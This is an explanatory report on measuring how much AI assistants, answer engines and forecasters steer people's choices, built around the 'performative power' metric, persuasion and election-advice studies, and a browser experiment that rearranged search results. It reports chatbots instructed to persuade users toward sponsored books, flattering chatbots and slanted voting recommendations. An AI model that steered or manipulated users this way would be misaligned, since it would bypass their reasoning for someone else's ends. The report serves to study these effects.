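# Measuring How Much AI Assistants, Answer Engines and Forecasters Steer People, and Whether the Measure Can Serve Safety

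## What it means for an AI system to steer people

An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions, gives advice and carries out tasks. An answer engine replies to a query with one written answer drawn from web sources, instead of a list of links like an older search engine. People use both for help with purchases, health, money and elections, and they act on published forecasts in much the same way. The firm behind such a service determines, by design or by default, which sources an answer draws on, which options come first and how the text describes them. When those choices change what people believe, buy or decide, the service steers them. Its steering capacity is how much it could steer people if the firm chose differently. A group of computer scientists has proposed a causal measure, performative power, that might quantify this capacity.

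NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, who spent hours in September 2026 going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and he leans left on immigration. For the Senate race, ChatGPT set out Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record on border enforcement. It found less material on her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and did not fill the gap with standard Democratic positions. That choice was defensible, but a system that filled the gap or searched different websites would have given Johnson a different comparison, and he might have voted differently.

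"Might" is as far as his case goes, because he had only the one conversation.

### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

The vote Johnson would have cast after a different conversation is a counterfactual, the outcome that would have followed if one thing had been different and everything else the same. Nobody can observe it, so the claim that an assistant changed one person's decision is always an inference. Effects on groups are easier to establish.

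In a randomized experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked frequent readers of e-books to pick one title from a real Kindle catalogue, which they would then receive. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored without telling the readers. Some readers used a chatbot that put sponsored books first in its row of recommendations and described them neutrally. Others had the same chat window and the same five language models, but the researchers had told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. Because readers were assigned to a version at random, the two groups should differ only by chance, apart from the chatbot version, and each can stand in for the other's counterfactual.

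When the chatbot described books neutrally, 26.8% of readers chose a sponsored one, compared with 61.2% when it used persuasion. The average effect is the difference between the two groups' averages, here 34.4 percentage points. The same result is a relative increase of 128%, which sounds far larger, so it matters which figure a headline uses. The average is also a net figure, since persuasion may have moved a few readers the other way. On this estimate, at least a third of readers would have chosen differently had the chatbot's wording been different, but the experiment cannot reveal which ones.

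A shift on an attitude scale is different from a change in voting intention. AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports experiments in which conversations with chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. About one American participant in 25, or four percent, switched the candidate they said they would vote for. The two figures are similar, but the first measures attitudes and the second measures stated voting intentions. David Rand, a senior author of the studies, added that voting intentions are not votes.

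### Forecasts that change what they predict

The idea behind performative power comes from the study of performative prediction, which is prediction that changes the outcome it is about. Suppose a navigation app forecasts light traffic on a road. Drivers see the forecast, switch to that road and fill it up, making the forecast wrong. A prediction can also help make itself true, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and so shows it prominently, making a click more likely.

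*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would alter the economy it described, and concluded that economic forecasting with the tools of theory and statistics was impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the navigation app announces no delay, and so many drivers take the road that the delay is 40 minutes. If it announces an hour, so few take it that the delay is five minutes. As long as traffic changes without sudden jumps as the announced delay changes, some announcement in between, perhaps 20 minutes, must attract exactly the traffic needed to make it true. A forecast's accuracy is therefore no evidence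 that it left people's behaviour unchanged, since the 20-minute forecast is correct and still affects which drivers take the road.

A firm that wants accurate predictions can learn how people behave, or it can push them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the second approach steering. They compare the distinction to the one economists draw between a seller who must accept the market price and a seller who can set it. The same thinking applies fairly easily to assistants. An assistant that names the candidate closest to a user's priorities, or the book a reader will enjoy, makes a prediction about that person, who may then act on it.

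Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) propose a measure of this in *Performative Power*. A firm's performative power is the furthest it could move people's outcomes, on average, from where they are now by changing its system in one of a stated set of ways. For the navigation app, it is how far different forecasts could shift the traffic. The firm need not have made any of these changes. An experiment on a single change gives a lower bound, because another change in the set might have a larger effect. If the book chatbot had been a live service with those readers as its users, the neutral version would have had a performative power over their choice of at least 34.4 percentage points.

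Besides wording, a firm can change which queries get an AI-written answer. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, sent the same 12,000 queries to Google in 2024 and again in 2025. The share of Covid queries that brought up an AI-written answer rose from 1% to 66%. Because the queries were the same, the increase reflects a change in Google's policy or technology, not in users' habits. The study did not measure how many people changed their views about Covid as a result.

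In a simple market model by Hardt and colleagues, a monopoly has the most performative power, and tailoring its decisions to each user increases that power. Rivals and outside options reduce it, and in the model it falls to zero when two firms offer interchangeable services. It is unclear whether rival assistants are interchangeable in that sense, since people build up a history with one of them.

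### Capacity, use, intent and harm

Arguments about persuasive AI tend to confuse a system's capacity to steer people with whether it is currently steering them, whether anyone intends it to, and whether anyone is worse off as a result. Any of these can be true without the others.

The book experiment shows that a model can have the ability to steer people without using it. The models were very persuasive under other instructions, but in the neutral version, readers who used the same models chose sponsored books about as often as readers who used an ordinary search page (22.4%; the difference was too small to distinguish from chance).

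A looser case comes from the 2026 midterms. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports a study in which researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had volunteers put election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. When volunteers named a priority and asked whom to choose, ChatGPT picked a candidate in 2 of 576 answers before the vote. A week after the vote, with the question in the past tense, it picked one in 34 of 616. ChatGPT could probably match candidates to priorities all along, and a restraint on doing so fell away, though the researchers cannot tell whether the end of the election or the change of tense was responsible. They recorded ChatGPT's answers, not any effect on voters, and the later answers came too late to change a vote.

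The navigation app steers drivers without intent, since nobody at the firm wants the road jammed. Chatbots can also give slanted answers without anyone intending it. For Hungary's 2026 election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe wrote fictional voter profiles from the parties' own positions and asked chatbots for advice. According to Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections*, ChatGPT failed to recommend the opposition party Tisza in 90% of tests with a detailed profile built to match it. The testers found no sign that anyone had engineered this. Gaps in the training data or Tisza's rapid rise after 2024 could explain it. The testers did not claim that the answers affected the election result.

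An attempt to steer people can also fail. In randomized trials in the UK, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found no difference in participants' beliefs between those who used ordinary chatbots and those who used chatbots instructed to flatter or persuade. In the book experiment, by contrast, one instruction more than doubled the share of people choosing sponsored books. The tasks may explain the difference, since looking up facts on political issues is quite unlike browsing for a novel. Either way, an instruction to persuade is poor evidence of an effect. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which covers nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants. How often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far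 people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

Intent is also hard to establish because it is unclear whose intent counts. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes intent from incentive. A recommendation system can have an incentive to make its users more predictable even if no engineer set that as a goal. Intent is easier to identify when it is written into the instructions, as in the book experiment.

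Influence can be harmless. In the same UK trials, people who researched political issues with a chatbot changed their beliefs and became better informed, learning as much as people who used a search engine. AI systems can also create a risk of harm that nobody intended. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in tests of seven chatbots and AI search features by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 5.9% of answers to practical questions about voting contained errors that could lead someone to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. Anthropic's Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines in Michigan later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that part of the testing went through its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive; the nonprofit said its own check of the web version gave comparable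 results. Nobody has counted the voters who missed a deadline because of such an answer.

Researchers disagree about what counts as harm. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, the wrong done by bypassing a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, the bad result that may or may not follow. When the book buyers were offered a dollar in place of their book, those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as the rest, which suggests they were not stuck with something they never wanted. But fewer than a quarter of them had noticed any bias, and once the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. These results suggest considerable process harm but little outcome harm. Hardt and colleagues write that "harm and power are two distinct normative concepts" and that going from one to the other takes further argument.

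Even large studies of real use often measure only the potential for harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for distorted beliefs or out-of-character decisions in fewer than one in a thousand of them. This rate does not show how many people actually formed such beliefs or made such decisions.

### Who wants the number

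A developer wants to know how much a model can steer people before deciding whether to ship it as it stands, add safeguards or hold it back. This capacity matters even if the developer has no wish to use it, because a customer or an intruder might. Google DeepMind published results on manipulation with its Gemini 3 Pro model, and the study by Akbulut and colleagues describes the methods behind them.

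An outside auditor has to decide whether a firm's public commitments hold in the product people use, and whether the firm caused a change in the answers. The result can depend on the choice of test, so an auditor could truthfully report either that ChatGPT almost never gives voting advice or that it usually does. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, required models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers. When Parikh switched off web search for a sample of 30 races, Grok made no choice in 27 of them, so its lean seems to have come largely from the sources it looked up. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok had declined the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect ordinary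 use. But in a Yale study described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations once users had shared their political views.

Regulators can warn the public, open an investigation, impose duties or forbid a practice. The Dutch data protection authority took the mildest of these steps in 2025, when it told voters not to use chatbots for voting advice after finding that the chatbots heavily over-recommended two of 15 parties (Erikson 2026, *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*). Lopsided answers were enough to justify a warning, but a ban requires more evidence. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids certain manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and a measure of a system's capacity to steer people does not establish that. Hardt and colleagues propose using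 performative power to flag markets that deserve a closer look, which is a much less demanding use than setting a legal limit.

This report asks whether anyone can measure how much a live assistant can steer people, given that its answers can change within a week and differ from one user to the next. It is a separate question whether such a measurement would be strong enough evidence to justify holding back a model, making a public finding against a company or imposing a legal duty.

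## Defining whose behaviour is measured, and against what

Anyone who wants to put a number on an assistant's steering capacity has to settle whose behaviour counts, which changes to the assistant to consider, how to measure the behaviour and what to compare it with. Hardt and colleagues build all of these choices into their formal definition of performative power:

$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}\left(z(u), z_f(u)\right)\right]$$

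$U$ is the population, the set of people whose behaviour the investigator cares about; $u$ is any one of them, and $|U|$ is how many there are. $F$ is the action set, the list of changes the firm could make, and $f$ is one change on that list. $z(u)$ is the person's outcome in the reference state, for example her probability of buying a certain brand with the service as it now runs. $z_f(u)$ is the outcome the same person would have if the firm made change $f$. The function dist gives the distance between the two outcomes. When the outcome is a single number, the distance is usually just the size of the difference, whichever way it went. Outcomes involve some chance, since an assistant can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over that chance. The sum and the division by $|U|$ then average over people. Finally, $\sup$, the supremum, is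 the largest average that any change in $F$ can produce. (Mathematicians write sup instead of max to cover cases where a series of changes gets ever closer to some value and never quite reaches it.)

Nobody can compute $P$ in full, because $z_f(u)$ is a counterfactual, but experiments can give a lower bound. The formula doesn't include prices, profits or rival firms. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage over market share, which an investigator can calculate only after deciding which services compete.

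### What each choice does to the number

In a hypothetical case, people consult an answer engine before buying a washing machine. It now names Brand A first, and 30% of the people who ask go on to buy Brand A. If it named Brand B first, 18% would buy Brand A, and if it left Brand A out, 6% would. An investigator who rules out omission gets a bound of 12 percentage points, while one who allows it gets 24.

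Adding changes to the action set can never lower $P$, because $P$ is the largest effect that any change in the set would have. For an assistant, the set might include rewording an answer, reordering the options, omitting some of them or drawing on different sources. Someone who wants to know what the firm might plausibly do next month would allow only modest changes, whereas someone worried about an intruder taking over the service would allow flagrant ones. Hardt and colleagues keep the set modest in their example of a platform that recommends two items to each viewer. They let the platform alter each item's score by just enough to swap the top two for every viewer at once. Such a limit is hard to set for an assistant, because changes in wording have no natural unit of size. One added sentence about leaking doors may reduce Brand A's sales more than a lower place in the list would.

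The choice of population matters just as much. Suppose one in ten of the engine's users ever asks about washing machines, and omitting Brand A moves purchases by 24 points among them. If it has no effect on the rest, it moves purchases by 2.4 points among all users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the general rule: if a group makes up a share α of the population, power over the population is at least α times power over the group. Effects on everyone else can only add to this, because distances are never negative. A large effect on a small group may therefore barely show in a figure for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

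The population can be a group other than users. Hardt and colleagues also apply the definition to video creators, who change a video's length, subject or description to get a better ranking. For an answer engine, the equivalent group is the publishers and manufacturers who want it to mention them. A firm might have little power over shoppers and a great deal over shops, so one figure cannot be used to estimate the other.

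The choices of outcome and distance are easier to overlook. If the investigator records only whether people buy Brand A, omitting it moves the outcome by 24 points. But Hardt and colleagues, in their recommendation example, record the probability that a viewer picks each item, counting "nothing" as an item, and add up the changes across all of them. Under that rule, the 24 points that Brand A loses reappear as gains for other brands or for buying nothing, so the distance is at least 48. Figures for two services are comparable only if they use the same rule. The measure can also come closer to capturing harm if the investigator chooses a distance that tracks what people themselves lose. Counting an hour of unwanted viewing as a greater distance than an hour of enjoyable viewing would be a step in that direction, but someone would have to justify the weights.

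### Compared with what

Hardt and colleagues take the service as it now runs as the reference state. Suppose the answer engine already names Brand B first, so 18% of people buy Brand A. The firm could lower that share to 6% by leaving Brand A out or raise it to 30% by restoring the old order, so it can move people at most 12 points from today's position. Under the old order, the figure was 24 points. The engine's performative power has halved, although it can bring about exactly the same outcomes as before. Hardt and colleagues prove that the outcomes of any two actions in the set lie at most $2P$ apart, so a firm in the middle of its range can move people by twice its measured power if it goes from one extreme to the other. An auditor who measures a service twice, a year apart, could see the figure fall even though the firm can steer people as much as before.

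Other possible reference states are a rival assistant, an ordinary search page, or no assistant. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the effect of persuasion is 34.4 points compared with the neutral chatbot, and would be 38.8 points compared with the search page. That difference is small, but it could be larger in other experiments.

The choice of comparison matters most to people who want to know whether an assistant does harm. Tappin, in the essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what people would have done otherwise, so a different comparison can change both the size and the sign of the effect. He discusses a study in *Science* that concluded that flattery by chatbots is harmful. People who talked through a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot were more convinced that they were in the right, and less inclined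 to apologize, than people who talked to a non-flattering one. But in one of the experiments, the researchers had told the non-flattering chatbot to view the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Many people would otherwise discuss a quarrel with a spouse or a friend, who may well take their side too. Tappin points out that the study did not make this comparison, but he does not claim that it would show the chatbot to be harmless.

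The other research he describes shows the same pattern. In one experiment, 15 minutes of conversation with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while people who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts felt no less lonely. The study did not compare these with time spent among friends. Chatbots instructed to persuade have a large effect when compared with no message and a smaller one when compared with written text. The evidence is mixed on whether they persuade people more than video advertisements do.

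Tappin argues that a chatbot's effect on society should be judged against whatever its use replaces. How much power the firm has over its users is a different question, and the current version of the chatbot is the natural starting point for answering it. Performative power is a distance, which has no sign, so it cannot show whether people ended up better or worse off, whatever the reference state. A chatbot that talks 10% of its users out of a bad loan gets the same score as one that talks 10% into it.

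The EU's AI Act does not settle the matter either. Article 5 refers to a decision that people "would not have otherwise taken", but Tappin points out that neither the Act nor its guidelines specify the alternative. It could be no AI, another version of the same AI, or whatever other information the person might have found. Performative power measured relative to the current version is relevant to the second reading but provides little evidence about the other two. The "no AI" reading is also likely to become harder to test because, as Tappin notes, once most people use chatbots, the friend someone would have called may be talking to a chatbot too.

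### Why one experiment gives only a floor

An experiment usually tests one action, so performative power may be far greater than the effect the experiment finds. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study of search advertising, which estimated that an advertisement in the first slot got 0.0048 more clicks per showing than it would in the second. That is an increase of 21%, since advertisements in the second slot got 0.023 clicks per showing. The search firm could swap the advertisements in the two slots, so its power over clicks is at least 0.0048 per showing. It could also move an advertisement to the bottom of the page or remove it, but the study doesn't estimate the effect of either.

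The usual experiment can also underestimate performative power because effects in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the answer engine starts describing Brand A as cheap and basic. Half its users want to save money, and their probability of buying Brand A rises from 30% to 40%. The other half want a machine that lasts, and theirs drops from 30% to 20%. Overall, 30% of people still buy Brand A, so an experiment that compares the average for users who saw the new description with the average for users who saw the old one would find no effect. Performative power averages the size of each user's change regardless of direction, so it is 10 points if this is the only action in the set. Researchers can detect some of these cancelled effects by recording users' preferences beforehand and comparing users with similar preferences, but they will miss effects that cancel out because of differences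 they did not record.

These experiments can therefore show that a system's effect exceeds a threshold, but not that it stays below one. Suppose a regulator decides that 20 points is cause for concern. An experiment on omission that finds an effect of 24 points shows, apart from sampling error, that the engine exceeds this threshold. An experiment on reordering that finds an effect of 12 points, or even zero, leaves the question open. A developer who says a system is safe because a persuasion test found little effect has shown only that one set of instructions had little effect on one group of people. To support the claim of safety, the developer needs an upper bound on the effect. Testing everything in the action set would provide one, but nobody can list every way of wording an answer.

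Trying many actions and reporting the largest effect gets closer to the true maximum. But if a tester tries 50 wordings on small groups, the one with the largest effect probably got there partly by luck, and the reported floor will be too high. The tester can correct for this by testing that wording again on new participants.

The floor also depends on non-interference, the assumption that what one person does is independent of what others were shown. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner think this is reasonable for clicks on advertisements over a short period, since people rarely see each other's clicks. The assumption is less safe for washing machines. If the engine dropped Brand A for everyone, Brand A might cut its price and win some buyers back, or shops might stop stocking it. A trial that changes the answer for a thousand people sets off neither reaction, so it would overstate the full effect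 in the first case and understate it in the second.

### What raises and lowers power in theory

A theory of how far people are willing to move could provide a ceiling instead. Hardt and colleagues derive one in a model called strategic classification, in which a firm accepts or rejects people and they change themselves, at a cost, to get accepted. Suppose a video platform decides which channels to promote, and promotion is worth 100 euros a month to a creator whose best alternative is worth 70. Her surplus from the platform, written Δγ in the paper, is 30 euros. She will spend up to 30 euros adapting her videos, since beyond that she would be better off elsewhere. If each minute she adds or cuts costs her 10 euros, she will go at most three minutes above or below the length she would naturally choose. The platform could therefore change the length of her videos by at most six minutes, from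 one end of that range to the other.

The general result is $P \le 2L\Delta\gamma$. $L$ is the largest distance a person can move per unit of cost, here a tenth of a minute per euro. The factor of 2 covers the case where the person has already moved to one edge of her range. If the alternative were also worth 100 euros, the surplus $\Delta\gamma$ would be zero, and the platform would have no power even with no other platform in the model.

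A firm with a single rule for everyone usually falls short of this ceiling. If the platform promotes all videos longer than ten minutes, creators who already make long videos have no reason to change, and those who make very short ones would have to change more than they are willing to. Only creators just under the line adjust. With a separate rule for each creator, the platform can move every one as far as she is willing to go, so full personalization reaches the ceiling.

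Competition can remove that power entirely. Hardt and colleagues consider two platforms with identical services, where everyone picks the one with the easier rule, at equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its rule alone. If one platform tightens its rule, all its creators move to the other, whose rule is unchanged, and keep making the same videos. If it relaxes its rule, it attracts everyone but loses money because it accepts too many poor videos. The paper excludes loss-making changes from the action set, so no action in the set has any effect and $P = 0$. The proof does not cover a firm that would accept losses for political influence, or an intruder who does not care about the firm's profits. It also assumes that the firms act separately. When users spread evenly over several otherwise identical firms, each has at most its share of a monopoly's power, but if the firms collude they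 regain all of it.

### Whether the model fits assistants

The model fits businesses that want an answer engine to mention them better than it fits the people who ask the engine questions. A manufacturer can study which pages the engine cites, estimate the cost of rewriting its own, and stop when the cost exceeds the return. Someone choosing a washing machine doesn't study citations or weigh costs and returns in this way.

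In the model, people know the rule and respond to it. But users of an assistant rarely know why it recommended one thing over another, and most of the persuaded readers in the book experiment noticed no bias. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) examines firms that exploit this gap by letting people respond to one model while another decides the outcome. The assumption that people weigh each change against its drawbacks is doubtful too. Sharma and colleagues found users who had Claude write emotionally significant personal messages and then appeared to send them word for word. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner themselves cite criticism that the model predicts sudden jumps in behaviour that often do not match what people do.

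The biggest problem with the ceiling is its dependence on cost. Buying Brand B instead of Brand A may cost a shopper nothing extra, and believing one account of a candidate's record instead of another takes no effort. $L$ is distance per unit of cost, so as the cost of moving approaches zero, $L$ grows without limit and $2L\Delta\gamma$ rules out nothing. The ceiling therefore limits steering only to the extent that being steered has a cost for people, and the worry about assistants is that this cost is low.

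The result on competition depends on people noticing when a service gets worse and leaving. Switching assistants is easy, and an ordinary search page is always available, but a user who cannot tell that the engine has left out Brand A has no reason to switch. Competition probably limits visible changes, such as intrusive advertising, more than it limits omissions or a slanted choice of sources. If so, the existence of several good assistants is weak evidence that any one of them has little power.

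An investigator can avoid relying on the model by measuring the effect on users who are free to leave. Hardt and colleagues note that this measurement accounts for competitors even when a regulator has overlooked them, because a service can no longer steer users who have switched to a rival. Participants in a laboratory experiment normally have to finish the task with the assistant the researchers gave them. Their results can therefore overstate the effect of the same change in a live service, so the measured effect is no longer a reliable lower bound.

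### Reach, acceptance and relevance

The definition gives a number for a service's power but doesn't explain why one service has more than another. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen (2025) takes the term "performative power" from Hardt and colleagues and broadens it to mean the capacity of a scientific prediction, model or classification to change what it describes. That capacity depends on how many people hear of the prediction, model or classification and who they are (reach), whether they believe it and act on it (acceptance), and whether it bears on something they care about or can affect (relevance). He writes that if he predicted a bank's collapse, nothing much would happen, whereas the same prediction from an influential think tank might start a run. A forecast that a cryptocurrency will soar has no effect if the people who hear it would never buy cryptocurrency, even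 if they believe the forecast.

The same three conditions apply to an assistant's answers. Millions of people may see an answer about a foreign election that none of them can vote in, and a warning about a washing machine comes too late for someone who bought one last week. Van Basshuysen gives no formula for combining the three conditions, so they are more useful for deciding where to run an experiment than for predicting its result.

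Van Basshuysen measures power differently from Hardt and colleagues in two ways. First, he compares the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had issued a prediction. For an assistant, the baseline is then no answer rather than today's answer. Second, he adds up the effects of all the predictions that could have been issued, while Hardt and colleagues count only the largest effect. Suppose a forecaster's warnings set off a bank run only when they put the chance of failure above 95%. The total effect across all possible forecasts is small because most of them do nothing, but performative power as Hardt and colleagues measure it is enormous because one forecast can bring the bank down. Someone concerned about rare disasters would want Hardt and colleagues' measure. Van Basshuysen concedes that what would happen without a prediction will be difficult to estimate in practice.

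He also argues that a prediction's power becomes a problem when it exceeds the prediction's quality, not when it reaches a particular level. A very influential prediction is welcome if it is good. His example is a 2010 finding by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that public debt above 90% of GDP is associated with shrinking economies. Governments cited it to justify austerity before a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and other flaws. By then several other economists had published similar results, which probably added to the finding's influence.

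Assistants could similarly reinforce each other if they draw on the same sources. Suppose five assistants each have a fifth of the users and all repeat the same mistake from the same website. Hardt and colleagues' definition changes one firm's system while the others stay as they are, so each firm's measured power would be at most a fifth of the power that the five have together. All five could score low even if most of their users came away believing something false.

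## Running an experiment on a search or answer service

Nobody appears to have measured the performative power of a live AI assistant. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) comes closest, with an experiment on ordinary web search that ran from September 2023 to January 2024. An antitrust case prompted the experiment. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion over an update that moved rival price-comparison sites down the results and gave Google's own shopping service a prominent box. The researchers wanted to measure how many clicks a change like that diverts, without needing Google's cooperation.

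### How Powermeter worked

Powermeter is an extension for the Chrome browser that can change how a web page looks on the user's own computer. When a participant searched on Google or Microsoft's Bing, the extension hid the page before it appeared, picked an arrangement at random, rearranged the results and revealed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Google had seven arrangements. One left the page unchanged, and three swapped a pair of results (first and second, first and third, or second and third). The other three hid the shopping box, hid the box and the advertisements, or hid both and swapped the first two results. The extension never added or rewrote anything. If a participant reloaded the page or repeated the search, the arrangement stayed the same.

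The researchers recruited 85 volunteers in person or by email. The volunteers left the extension running during their everyday searches and made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when people may behave differently because they know someone is watching. They also discarded any click for which the extension could not reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

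The main quantity they estimated is the performativity gap, the change in a result's click rate when the platform uses a different arrangement:

$$\delta_i(a') = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{C_q(a') = c_i\}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{C_q(a_0) = c_i\}\right]$$

Here $a_0$ is the usual arrangement, $a'$ is the alternative, and $c_i$ is the result that normally appears in position $i$. $C_q(a)$ is whatever the user clicks after query $q$ under arrangement $a$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the user clicks $c_i$ and 0 otherwise, so its average over queries is the click rate of $c_i$.

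Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one, a gap of −0.19. Algorithmic distortion, written β, is the size of the gap as a share of the usual click rate. Here it is 0.19/0.43, or 0.44, meaning the result lost 44% of its clicks. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by 63%. On Bing, moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 53%, but that figure rests on only about 600 searches. Whichever result came first got the most clicks, but Google's own top choice got more in that place than its replacements did, so position did not explain the whole effect.

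As with any experiment on a few actions, the size of the gap is only a lower bound on performative power, here over clicks.

### From a click rate to a share of a site's traffic

The largest effect the researchers report comes from searches where Google shows a shopping box, which made up 3.2% of the total. They compared a page that had neither the box nor advertisements and listed a result first with a page that had both and listed the same result second. The result lost 66% of its clicks, or about 25 percentage points. Adding the box and advertisements without moving the result down reduced its clicks by 44%.

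The 66% is measured from a different starting point than Google's live page, which already has the box and the advertisements. That suits an antitrust case, where the question is what Google's past conduct did to its rivals. If the live page is the reference state, as in the definition by Hardt and colleagues, the largest effect in these figures comes from hiding the box and the advertisements, which would raise the top result's click rate by about 17 percentage points. The estimates are rougher than the drop from 43% to 24% because they come from fewer than 2,000 clicks spread over seven arrangements.

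Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then work through a thought experiment to show what the 66% could mean for a price-comparison site. Suppose that 80% of the site's referrals come from Google, and that 70% of those arrive while the site is one of the top two results. The Commission's decision gives some support to the 80%, since it put Google's share of traffic to such services at up to 82%. They assume that distortion is a fifth lower in second place than in first, and cautiously apply the lower value to both: 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.53. The share of the site's traffic that Google can redirect is then

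$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.53 \approx 0.30$$

The result depends heavily on the 66%. Across all Google searches, the top result lost 44% of its clicks when moved down one place, and using that figure instead gives about 20%. The calculation also assumes that people who no longer click the site on Google don't reach it another way, such as by typing its address, though some regular customers probably would.

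### Reusing someone else's experiment

An investigator who cannot run an experiment can sometimes use a published estimate of the causal effect of swapping two positions. That estimate is a lower bound on the platform's power to move clicks. Hardt and colleagues got their bound from search advertising this way (0.0048 clicks per showing, or 21%).

The original study does not have to be randomized. Narayanan and Kalyanam, for example, studied search advertising with a regression discontinuity design, which compares ads that narrowly won a slot with ads that narrowly missed it. But the estimate has to be for the population and outcome the investigator cares about, and the platform has to be able to make the swap.

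Borrowed figures also need converting to the same baseline before anyone compares them. The 21% is a gain measured from the second slot. Measured as a loss from the first slot, as in Powermeter, the same 0.0048 clicks is about 17%, against 44% for an ordinary Google result. The two effects differ far more in absolute terms, 0.0048 against 0.19, because people seldom click on advertisements.

### What could make the result wrong

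Powermeter chose a new arrangement for every search, so one person saw several. The estimate is valid only if the arrangement on one search doesn't affect what the person does on the next. This is the non-interference assumption applied to searches instead of people. It would fail if participants learned to scroll further down after repeatedly finding poor results at the top. The researchers therefore kept the changes small, and feedback from a test round gave no sign that users noticed them. An earlier experiment on Bing, which featured in the Commission's case, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. Such experiments can test only changes too small to alter users' habits, so they are likely to miss the platform's largest possible effect.

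The extension sent a record only when a participant clicked something, so searches that ended without a click were apparently not recorded. The 43% is best read as a share of clicks, not of searches. If a worse arrangement made some people give up without clicking, Powermeter would not have detected it. That may have mattered little in 2023, but it matters a lot for pages where people can read an answer and leave.

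The volunteers were also a convenience sample. To protect their privacy, the researchers stored neither the queries nor the sites people visited, so they cannot say whether position matters more when people search for medical advice than when they look for a hotel.

### When an answer sits above the links

In May 2024 Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States. These AI-written summaries usually appear above the links, but only for some queries. Aral and colleagues got one for 67% of their US queries in 2025. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, got one for 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest, and just over half of the sample was about sport. Anyone reporting Google's power per search therefore has to say whose searches the figure covers.

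UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. This descriptive figure does not show how much AI Overviews contributed, since some people were always looking for a fact they could read on the results page.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025 to compare searches with and without an overview. On pages with an overview, people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the overview in 1%. On pages without one, they clicked on a search result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one. The researchers note that these differences are correlations.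 Google tends to show overviews for long queries and questions, and people who ask such questions may click less anyway. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for the length and form of the query, but they could not allow for every other factor. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost an overview by then.

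A staggered release gets closer to a causal estimate. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared traffic across languages, because overviews became standard in the United States in 2024 but not yet in Germany or France. They tracked visits from search engines to both versions of about half a million Wikipedia articles that exist in English and German, and of a similar set in English and French. After May 2024, traffic to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones. They estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month. Xu and colleagues cite this study for a decline of about 15%, well above its current estimates.

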